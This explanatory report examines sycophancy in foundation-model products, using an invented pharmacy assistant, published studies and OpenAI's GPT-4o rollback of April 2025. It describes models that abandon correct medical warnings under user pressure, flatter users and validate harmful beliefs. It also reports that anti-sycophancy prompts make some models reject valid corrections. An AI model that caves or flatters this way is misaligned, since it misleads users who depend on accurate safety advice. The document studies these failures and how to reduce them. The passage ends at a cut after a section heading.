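# Who must fix behavioral defects when a specialist product is built on a foundation model

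## How a specialist product is built on a foundation model, and who can change what

A foundation model is a large, general AI model that other companies build products on. The company that trains the model and offers it to others, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, is the model provider. A product maker turns the model into something narrower, such as a hiring tool or a talking toy. The buyer is often a customer organisation, such as a hospital, employer or shop, which provides the product to its own staff or customers. Behavioral defects are recurring tendencies in how a model responds that make the product unfit for its purpose. Unlike outages and security holes, they occur while the product is running normally, and the problem is in what it tells people. Any of these organisations may have introduced the defect, and the one that receives the complaint often can't fix the cause.

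For example, a pharmacy chain might offer its customers a medication assistant that a small firm built on a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and which the firm reaches over the internet. A customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant correctly answers that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that he should talk to the pharmacist first. He replies that he doesn't think that's right. The assistant apologises and tells him the two are fine together.

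The customer is invented, but the behavior is common. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 language models on 600 scripted health conversations, a third of them about medication, in which a patient pressed an unsafe belief harder at each of five turns. The models endorsed the belief in 5.9% of answers to the opening question and 75.7% of answers to the final challenge, which shows that a model can give the right medical answer at first and later abandon it. In one conversation about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), a model gave safe advice for three turns and then gave in to the patient. Most of the 20 models were small or openly downloadable, and none was a current flagship, so the figures are a poor guide to the best systems on sale.

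Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the chain into four roles: the foundation model provider, the fine-tuner who trains the model further, the integrator who embeds it in a product, and the deployer who uses the product professionally. The small firm is the integrator, and would be a fine-tuner too if it retrained the model. The pharmacy chain is the deployer. (Many computer scientists use "deployer" for the small firm instead, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

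### From training to the shop counter

The provider starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Most of the assistant's information about warfarin comes from this stage. Post-training follows, and it affects how the model responds more than the information it has learned. Human raters compare responses, and further training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Some providers also train it on written principles. Only the provider can redo either stage for a hosted model. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, list the data, expertise and computing power required among the barriers that keep most organisations from building such models.

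The provider also sets defaults for everyone who uses the hosted model, including the model version, the filters and, often, some standing instructions.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it can involve both companies. The small firm could write a few thousand conversations in which an assistant holds to a correct warning, and train the model on those. If the model is hosted, the firm can do this only through the provider's tools, and only if the provider offers them for that model.

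The product maker writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. For example, it might tell the assistant not to withdraw an interaction warning merely because a customer objects. According to *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), the provider's instructions outrank the product maker's, which outrank the user's. The product maker can add to the provider's instructions but cannot edit them, and usually cannot read them.

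Many products also retrieve documents. When the customer names two drugs, the firm's software can look them up in an interaction database and paste the entry into the model's input. This only partly prevents the model from abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) imitated retrieval by placing the verified answer to a medical question in the system prompt. Among models that had first answered correctly, 6.3% of responses switched to the user's false claim after a challenge, compared with 7.8% without the verified text. The benefit looks larger after adjustment for differences between questions and models, with the odds of switching 2.3 times as high when the text was missing.

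The firm can check the model's output before the customer reads it. For example, it could write a rule that blocks any reply calling a drug pair safe when the database lists an interaction. The rule would protect this customer, though the model would remain just as sycophantic. The firm can also change the interface by showing the warning in a fixed box outside the chat, where arguing with the model won't remove it, or by adding a button that calls the pharmacist.

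Finally, the pharmacy chain decides who uses the assistant and who supervises it. In experiments by Ping and colleagues, the odds that a model gave way when challenged were 2.6 times as high if the user claimed to be a physician as they were for a layperson, so a tool that behaves acceptably with shoppers may do worse with pharmacy staff. Staff can catch a wrong answer about drugs, but they are poorly placed to trace its cause. *Guidance for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Community Pharmacy Practice*, which draws on pharmacists in Ontario, states that few pharmacists have the technical background to understand how AI works and that most probably use it passively.

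### Hosted models and downloadable ones

Some providers publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses. A product maker that downloads them can run the model on its own machines, fine-tune it without needing permission, and keep one version for as long as it likes. Ping and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because they could hold each model fixed across 1.2 million trials, whereas a hosted model may change without notice. They add that privacy rules push clinical users towards running models themselves.

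If the provider of a hosted model makes it less likely to give way, the pharmacy assistant improves the same day, with no work by the small firm. A bad update would reach the assistant just as fast. The provider cannot change downloaded copies, which stay as they are until the product maker installs something new. Teichmann notes that the EU AI Act relaxes some duties on openly released models because the provider has given up control.

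A small company that adapts an open model has the weights, but Teichmann doubts that it could run the massive retraining needed to fix a fault in the base model. Teichmann suggests that the company's duty might reasonably be to document the model's limits and test how it performs in the company's own narrow use.

The product maker can also switch models, whether hosted or downloaded, but it then has to test its own product again, because published scores are an unreliable basis for choosing a model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, abandoned only 0.4% of its correct answers in the tests by Ping and colleagues, the best result of five. In MedPRESS, the same model endorsed the patient's unsafe belief in 34.9% of its answers. MedPRESS applied pressure over several turns and counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the belief, even with caveats. Results also depend on the kind of pressure.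 Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that a small Qwen model gave way more often to bare doubt than to an emotional appeal, while a small Llama model did the reverse.

### Sycophancy and where it comes from

The assistant's failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when doing so makes its answer less accurate or harms the user's interests. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for it with three conditions that must all hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or an objection; the response shifts towards it; and the shift makes the response less well grounded, less independent or less willing to correct. If the customer had replied that his doctor took him off warfarin last year, revising the warning would have been sound reasoning, because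 he would have supplied a relevant fact.

Preference training produces the tendency in a fairly mechanical way. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that predicts those picks. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses while holding it near its starting point. If raters lean even slightly towards responses that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. In the idealised case where training reaches its optimum, each response's new probability is

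new probability = old probability × e^(βr) ÷ Z

where r is the response's reward, β measures how hard training pushes, and Z rescales the total to one. Suppose that before this stage a model agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time, and that the factor e^(βr) averages 2 for agreeing responses and 1 for correcting ones. Agreement then rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. A model that almost never agreed with the belief to begin with would hardly move, since there would be little to multiply.

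*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues, found that responses matching a user's views are more likely to be preferred in existing human data, as summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, found that preference datasets also reward a broader "social" sycophancy, such as validating users and leaving their assumptions unchallenged. Shapira and colleagues measured the resulting reward gaps and found that they shifted behavior in every configuration tested. These findings place the main cause in post-training, which the small firm does not control. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

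### Caving and correcting

Two rates measure how a model handles challenges to its answers. The caving rate is the share of initially correct answers that it abandons when challenged without new evidence. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when validly challenged. A good model has a low caving rate and a high correction rate. Either rate alone can mislead, because a model that never changes its mind has a caving rate of zero but would also keep telling a customer that a dangerous combination is safe after he had read out the leaflet's warning.

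Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, produced almost exactly that model by adding a fixed push to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The caving rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not improve. The challenge in these tests was only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which was valid only in the sense that some of the answers were wrong.

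Lee also gives the arithmetic that joins the two rates. If a is the share of questions the model first gets right, k the caving rate and c the correction rate, a challenge to every answer changes accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B, giving full-length replies on a general-knowledge test, started at 66% correct. When challenged, it gave up 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, for a gain of 5.7 percentage points. The two smaller models that Aamir and Bin Adil tested switched to a wrong answer in 42% and 43% of the cases where they had been right, and corrected only 13% and 14% of their wrong answers. At those rates, a challenge lowers accuracy for any model that is right more than about a quarter of the time. These figures leave out replies that drop the correct answer without settling on another, which made up a further 8.2% of cases for the Llama model. A pharmacy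 should count those too, since a customer who loses the warning is in danger whether or not the assistant replaces it with a false statement.

Product makers commonly set the maximum reply length, which can affect how a model responds to being challenged. When Lee capped replies at 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the correction rate of Qwen3-4B fell from 43.2% to 12.3%. Caving also fell, but by much less, and the gain from being challenged disappeared. A firm that keeps answers short to suit a phone screen may be removing much of the model's ability to correct itself, even if no one upstream has changed anything. Lee's models were small and the questions multiple-choice, so the size of the effect in a real assistant is unknown. A pharmacy also should not simply maximise accuracy, since losing one true warning about bleeding can outweigh correcting several harmless errors.

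### Three meanings of "must fix"

Asking who must fix the pharmacy assistant combines three questions: which company can repair it, which company has a legal or contractual duty to repair it, and who pays if nobody repairs it.

The party able to fix a defect, the party with a duty to fix it and the party that pays for the harm can be different. The model provider is best able to reduce the tendency itself, and the small firm can stop it reaching this customer. A duty may still fall on a company that can do neither. Cobbe and colleagues made this complaint about the draft EU AI Act. Under that draft, a business that used a hosted model for a purpose its provider had not intended could become answerable for how the model was trained and tested, which it could not influence, while the provider faced no obligation. The final Act does place duties on model providers. The customer who bleeds is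 the first to bear the loss, and regulators' fines do not change that because, as Teichmann points out, they do not directly compensate the people harmed.

Scholars have proposed criteria for where duties ought to fall. Teichmann uses four:

- Control: responsibility grows with power over how the system is designed or works. The provider controls post-training, the firm controls the prompt and the output checks, and the chain controls whether a pharmacist is at hand.
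- Foreseeability: duties go to whoever could reasonably anticipate the harm. The provider can foresee that its model gives way under pressure, but the firm is far better placed to foresee that this will mean losing warnings about drug interactions.
- Benefit: those who profit should carry a matching share of the burden. All three companies profit.
- Capability: duties go to those with the skill, money and access to carry them out. Only the provider can retrain the hosted model, and only the chain can put a trained person beside it.

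Teichmann argues that these criteria together ensure that no company is given tasks it cannot do and none can pass the blame along. That seems too optimistic, because the benefit criterion hardly distinguishes the companies and the list has no rule for cases where the other criteria point to different companies. Here the provider can best treat the cause and the firm can most cheaply prevent the injury, so each can reasonably argue that the other should act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar list of contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity, and its "knowledge" criterion raises another difficulty.

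Cobbe and colleagues write that a company in these supply chains generally knows whom it deals with directly, perhaps whom those partners deal with, and little beyond that, a limit they call the "accountability horizon." The model provider may not know that a pharmacy uses its model, and the firm that built the product does not know how raters scored disagreement during post-training. Faults pass easily down the supply chain, and a company at the end, such as the pharmacy that receives a customer's complaint, may notice only unexpected behavior, with no way to tell where it began. Neumann and colleagues conclude that, depending on the supply chain, there may be no party well placed to know even the full set of instructions that shape a response. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* attributes part of this lack of shared information to commercial confidentiality, and adds that some risks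 arise only from the way components interact, in which case no single company had the knowledge to share.

Outsiders can't see the whole supply chain either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations and the links between them. The search began from 36 large model providers, so the map is densest around those companies and sparser towards the small firms and pharmacy chains at the other end. It also omits private deals, which would usually include the agreement between the small firm and its model provider.

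## A defect made and removed by the model provider: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the general model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far more than the company had intended, and within five days OpenAI had begun restoring the old one. OpenAI published two accounts of its own mistake, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in the week of the rollback and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged any independent check.

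The model gave in to users on questions of fact, and OpenAI wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In one of the user reports that Georgetown Law collected, a person told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

### What the update changed

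OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each update, it tested many small post-training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The candidate changes for April included using user feedback differently, changing memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and using fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

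During training, OpenAI scores each response on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a reply that corrects the user at 1.0 and one that agrees at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 80% of the weight, the correcting reply scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the agreeing reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes towards agreement even though the primary signal has not changed. OpenAI has not published the real weights or said how much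 each change contributed. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

In its first account, OpenAI described the error as focusing too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one reply just after reading it. A pharmacy customer who reads that his two drugs are safe together may well click it, because any bleeding caused by the combination would come later.

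### Why the tests did not stop it

Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, also discourages sycophancy.

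OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the model. This was weak evidence, because a model that pleases people too much should also do well on such a test. The test relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to earn.

The only warning came from OpenAI's model designers, who spend time talking to each candidate model before launch. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI weighed their impression against good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

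### The patch and the rollback

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, published both versions. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

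An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, at first blamed the system prompt, writing that the model had launched with one that had unintended effects. Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase did not cause the problem and the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. The cause affects who can make the repair, because any product maker can rewrite its own system prompt, but only the provider can undo bad training on a hosted model.

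OpenAI could patch the prompt in hours because a prompt is only text. The patch did not change the model's weights, so the new instruction had to counteract a learned tendency in every conversation. OpenAI claimed only that the patch quickly reduced much of the harm. The patch also applied only to ChatGPT, so a separate product built on the same model would have needed its own.

The rollback began on 28 April and took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it took that long to keep the service stable. On 29 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users were back on the old version and paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI still had the earlier version, so it could switch back without retraining. OpenAI's training had caused the defect, and a single rollback removed it for all users,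 who didn't have to do anything.

The rollback worked because the defect was new. A rollback cannot remove a tendency that the old version shares, such as sycophancy in general. Sanmi Koyejo, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune that a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models, according to Georgetown Law. A year later, according to figures that Willison quotes, Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

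OpenAI was also unusually well placed to notice the problem. It ran both the model and the finished product, and it had 500 million weekly users, so within a weekend it had the evidence and could act on it. A small firm selling a pharmacy assistant might need months to receive enough complaints to see a pattern, and would then have to persuade another company to change the model.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

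OpenAI promised to treat behavioral problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models earlier, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the blocking rule but thought OpenAI had learned too little. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he objects that OpenAI never committed to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, and that adding a sycophancy test guards only against a repeat of the same failure. He wants a test for every principle in the Model Spec. The first objection seems stronger, because OpenAI promised to measure more of the Model Spec but did not commit to removing the ratings that created the pressure.

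Outsiders can check only some of these promises. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The company now announces small changes too, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teaser phrases like "You'll never believe".

OpenAI has kept its promise about limitations less consistently. Its notes for a new voice mode in June 2025 listed some, but its notes for five updates to the style or accuracy of ChatGPT's default models between January and May 2026 list none. Mistakes also still reach users. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on the extended setting while reducing it on the standard and light settings, and did not restore it until 4 February. OpenAI does not disclose the launches it stops under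 its blocking rule. In a follow-up, Georgetown Law (2025) called for companies to keep a public log of incidents and corrections and to document who authorised each release.

### Which product makers received the update

Product makers use OpenAI's models through its API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive replies. Each request names a model. Some names refer to a fixed, dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Others are aliases, which OpenAI can point to a different version at any time.

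In spring 2025 the plain name gpt-4o was an alias for that August 2024 version, according to a reply, apparently from an OpenAI employee, in the developer forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. The update therefore did not affect products that used either name. A second alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using. A month before the update, Willison (2025) warned that this alias was risky to build on because it tended to change without notice.

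It is unclear whether chatgpt-4o-latest ever carried the faulty version. On launch day, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the update was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to developers. But the alias was meant to follow ChatGPT, and OpenAI had announced the previous update, in March, for both at once. OpenAI did not mention the API in its April release note or in either account of the episode, and its *Changelog* for developers has no entry dated between 24 and 29 April. A product maker using the alias could not have learned from any of these sources whether its product had become more sycophantic that weekend.

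OpenAI is now more open about such updates. Between May and November 2026, it logged six updates to a successor alias, chat-latest, each time recommending its numbered models for finished products. But a product maker who learns of a change from a log entry that same day still has no time to test before it takes effect.

### Staying on a dated version, and when it ends

Pinning means naming a dated version of the model in the product's software so that the provider's updates don't affect the product. The pharmacy firm could test its assistant on one version, measure how often it gives in to users, and expect much the same results next month. When OpenAI moved some of its audio aliases to new versions in January 2026, it listed the older dated names for customers who wanted to keep using those versions. Pinning blocks repairs as well as new faults, so if the provider trains a less sycophantic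 version, a pinned product will keep giving in to users until its maker switches to that version.

Model names without a date offer less protection. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their handling of images, and advised developers whose products use images to rerun their evaluations. It kept the same model names, so the fix reached products in the same way a harmful change would have.

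Pinning also works only as long as the provider keeps the old version running. OpenAI's page of model retirements promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants such as chat versions. For previews, it may give as little as two weeks. Notice can be shorter where safety or compliance requires it, and contracts with particular customers may set different terms. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. For the two dated versions of GPT-4o still on the list, it gave three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the page doesn't explain the shorter period. A firm that adopted the August 2024 version at its release could have used it for about 29 months.

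People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had much less warning than developers did. OpenAI removed it without notice in August 2025, when GPT-5 arrived. After complaints, OpenAI brought the model back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as Willison (2025) recorded. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. Developers had about three months' notice before API access to chatgpt-4o-latest ended that same month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

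A forced move to a new model can bring back a defect that the product maker had already dealt with. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that it is impossible to prevent a new model from doing worse on some uses, especially where developers had tuned their prompts to the old model's quirks. OpenAI suggests replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna, which is two generations newer. The pharmacy firm would have to repeat its tests and perhaps rewrite its system prompt.

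If a firm misses the deadline, the result depends on the provider. At OpenAI, a retired model stops accepting requests, so the product breaks and somebody notices. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, scheduled automatic upgrades for standard deployments of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, starting on 9 March 2026, three weeks before that version retired. An automatic upgrade keeps the assistant running, but on a model the firm may never have tested. This is arguably worse for behavioral defects, because an assistant that has started to omit warnings about drug interactions still appears to work.

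OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the models they came from, while Microsoft retires them on a separate schedule. If the pharmacy firm had fine-tuned GPT-4o to hold on to correct warnings, it would lose that version on 14 January 2027. It could not then repeat the training on a newer model through OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning service, which will stop accepting new jobs on 6 January.

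## Experiments on telling a model not to cave

The pharmacy firm's quickest fix is to add an instruction to the system prompt, which is what OpenAI tried first with GPT-4o. Researchers have tested instructions against sycophancy on dozens of models. These instructions work well on some recent models but have no effect or do harm on others, and they can make a model reject valid corrections.

### What a system prompt can change

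The model receives the system prompt and the customer's messages as one stretch of text, with markers showing who sent each part. Providers train their models to give more weight to the product maker's part, a ranking OpenAI (2025) set out in the April version of its Model Spec. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a model should obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in October 2026.

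These rules give the pharmacy firm a lot of freedom. It can change the assistant's default style, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as warm, empathetic and open to adaptation. It can also tell the assistant to keep warnings about drug interactions, since that instruction isn't harmful. But it cannot make the assistant explain how to commit self-harm, which is one of OpenAI's examples.

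A permitted instruction can still fail, because the Model Spec only describes the behavior OpenAI wants, and training determines what the model does. The ranking also settles conflicts between instructions, but "I don't think that's right" is a claim about drugs rather than an instruction, so the model still has to give it some weight. The firm's prompt can influence that weight but can't determine it.

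Providers run into the same limit. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of odd habits that models pick up from their training data, tested Claude with the published system prompts that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The habits appeared much less often with the prompts in place, but they did not disappear.

### Prompts that help and prompts that backfire

The best results so far come from recent models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Another model played a user who pressed for agreement over five messages and adapted to each reply, and a third model graded the conversation. With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models failed in 26.2% to 64.4% of 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. With a prompt that put accuracy first, all eight improved. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4%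 to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. Kimi K3 still failed in 22.3% of scenarios, the most of any model. Nearly all the remaining failures were mild.

The starting failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built each scenario twice and, when the two versions gave different results, kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. This selection casts less doubt on the improvement, since each model faced the same scenarios under both prompts.

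The accuracy prompt also made the models colder. In another 110 scenarios, graders checked whether the model acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed this test 5.5% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 41.8% with the accuracy prompt, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.9% and 25.5% of the time. This coldness is a safety problem because a frightened customer who gets a curt lecture about bleeding may stop asking questions. A third prompt, which asked for both warmth and firmness, cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models that received it, without making them colder. But the researchers had tuned that prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

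Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from prompts in *Beacon*. They gave twelve models 75 personal and ethical questions, each with one well-reasoned reply and one flattering one, and asked which reply was better. They then wrote a corrective prompt for each model, aimed at the kinds of mistake it had made, and ran the test again.

| Model | Agreement with human raters before (%) | After the corrective prompt (%) |
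|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 94.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.3 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0 | 78.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Command R+ | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.7 | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Six models got worse, two got better and four did not change. With 75 questions, each answer counts for 1.3 points, so the changes for Mixtral, DeepSeek Chat and Claude are one answer each. Gemma's score fell by 24 answers. The three lowest scores mostly reflect replies in the wrong format, so they are weak evidence about flattery.

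The wording of the prompts may explain some of the damage. They were long and harsh, and several told the model to reward conviction and punish phrases such as "it depends", even though good advice often depends on the circumstances, especially advice about medicines. The test also involved no pushback, and its models are mostly older than those in *FIGS*, so it is weak evidence about how a current assistant would respond to a customer who objects. It does show that a firm can make its product worse with a carefully targeted prompt against flattery.

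Other tests fall between these two. Lee capped replies from the small model Qwen3-4B at 96 tokens and told it not to change its answer without a reason, and the caving rate fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) added the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" to yes-or-no questions. The instruction made some models more sycophantic, and even Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, which responded best, were still sometimes sycophantic. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models in several languages and reports that the best single countermeasure cut sycophancy by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model.

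### Clinical guidelines under sustained pressure

A product maker can go further and put the right answer in the prompt. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 models in October 2025. Each model played an emergency doctor, and its system prompt contained the relevant medical guideline and an instruction to be helpful and empathetic. A simulated patient then asked, over ten exchanges, for something the guideline advised against: opioids for a strained back, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a low-risk headache.

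In 75 conversations with each model, Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never did. Six of the 19 models gave in more than half the time. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but agreed to the CT scan in 52% of cases, a weakness that an average could hide. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first cited the evidence against a scan but had ordered one by the third round, even though the guideline was still in its prompt.

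Peng and colleagues conclude that prompts alone cannot make clinical systems safe. Their experiment supports that for most of the models, but it had no comparison runs without the guideline, so it can't show how often the prompt stopped a model from giving in. It shows more clearly that the choice of model, which the pharmacy firm makes itself, can matter far more than the patient's tactic. Across models, each of the five tactics succeeded 35% to 39% of the time, while individual models ranged from never giving in to always giving in.

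An earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models with medical requests that were illogical on their own terms. According to Peng and colleagues, even the most advanced models initially complied with up to 100% of them.

Newer models do better, but they still sometimes give in. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues gave nine models 1,391 medical cases. A simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning any new symptom. When the diagnosis was plausible, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient named a disease the researchers had made up, those rates fell to zero and 2.8%, but Gemma 3 27B accepted the made-up disease half the time.

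### When the model stops accepting corrections

All these studies mainly measure caving. A worked example shows what can happen to valid corrections at the same time.

Suppose the pharmacy firm tests its assistant on 1,000 questions and challenges every answer. The assistant first gets 900 right. When challenged, it caves on 180 of those (20%) and corrects 50 of the 100 it got wrong (50%), so it ends with 770 correct answers. The firm then adds "do not change your answer" to the system prompt and repeats the test. The assistant now caves on 18 of its correct answers (2%) and corrects 5 of its wrong ones (5%), so it ends with 887 correct answers.

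The assistant now gets 117 more answers right, which the firm may well see as a success. But it also rejects 95 of the 100 valid challenges, up from 50.

The accuracy figure even rewards this. By Lee's break-even rule, challenging every answer raises accuracy only if the share of answers that were right at the start is below

c ÷ (c + k)

where c is the correction rate and k the caving rate. In the example this comes to 71% both before and after the new prompt, because the prompt divided both rates by ten. The assistant starts at 90%, well above that, so changing its mind costs more than it gains, and a model that ignored every customer would score 900.

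The prompt saves 162 right answers but loses 45 corrections, so it does more harm than good if a missed correction is over 3.6 times as bad as an abandoned right answer. A missed correction could be that bad when a customer is trying to correct a mistake about his allergy. Real customers also probably object more often when the assistant is wrong, so corrections matter more in practice than in this test.

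Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found signs of this problem in GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. They added a claim to each question and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. In half the cases, the model had been wrong and the claim was right. They then added system prompts against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The models adopted fewer claims from the user, but also fewer from the trustworthy sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 out of a maximum of 1).

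These figures cover both right and wrong claims, so some of the loss of trust was probably good. Still, the pharmacy firm should worry that an instruction about stubborn customers might make the assistant give less weight to the entries it is given from the interaction database.

The same pattern appears between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted fewer claims than Claude Sonnet 5 from both users and trustworthy sources. It adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet, and it adopted 27% of the trustworthy sources' claims, compared with 98% for Sonnet. The figures for users' claims alone would make Opus look much safer.

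Shapira and colleagues found that telling small models not to cave could make them less accurate even when nobody was objecting. One of their prompts cut the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B abandoned under pushback from 84.7% to 25.1%, but it also cut the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 57.0% to 35.9%. When the user gave an argument for the wrong answer, the share of right answers abandoned fell only from 89.7% to 79.2%. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) often saw a similar trade-off after retraining small models, so prompts are not the only cause.

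*FIGS* offers some reassurance. Its graders checked whether each model changed its position when the user supplied good new evidence, and no model failed under either the ordinary or the accuracy prompt. But the check may be too easy, and Pulipaka and colleagues treat it mainly as confirmation that their scoring does not penalize justified changes of mind. The pharmacy firm would do better to measure both rates itself, using objections that contain real facts as well as objections that only express doubt.

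### Checks built around the model

The firm can also leave the model's tendency alone and design the product so that it does less damage.

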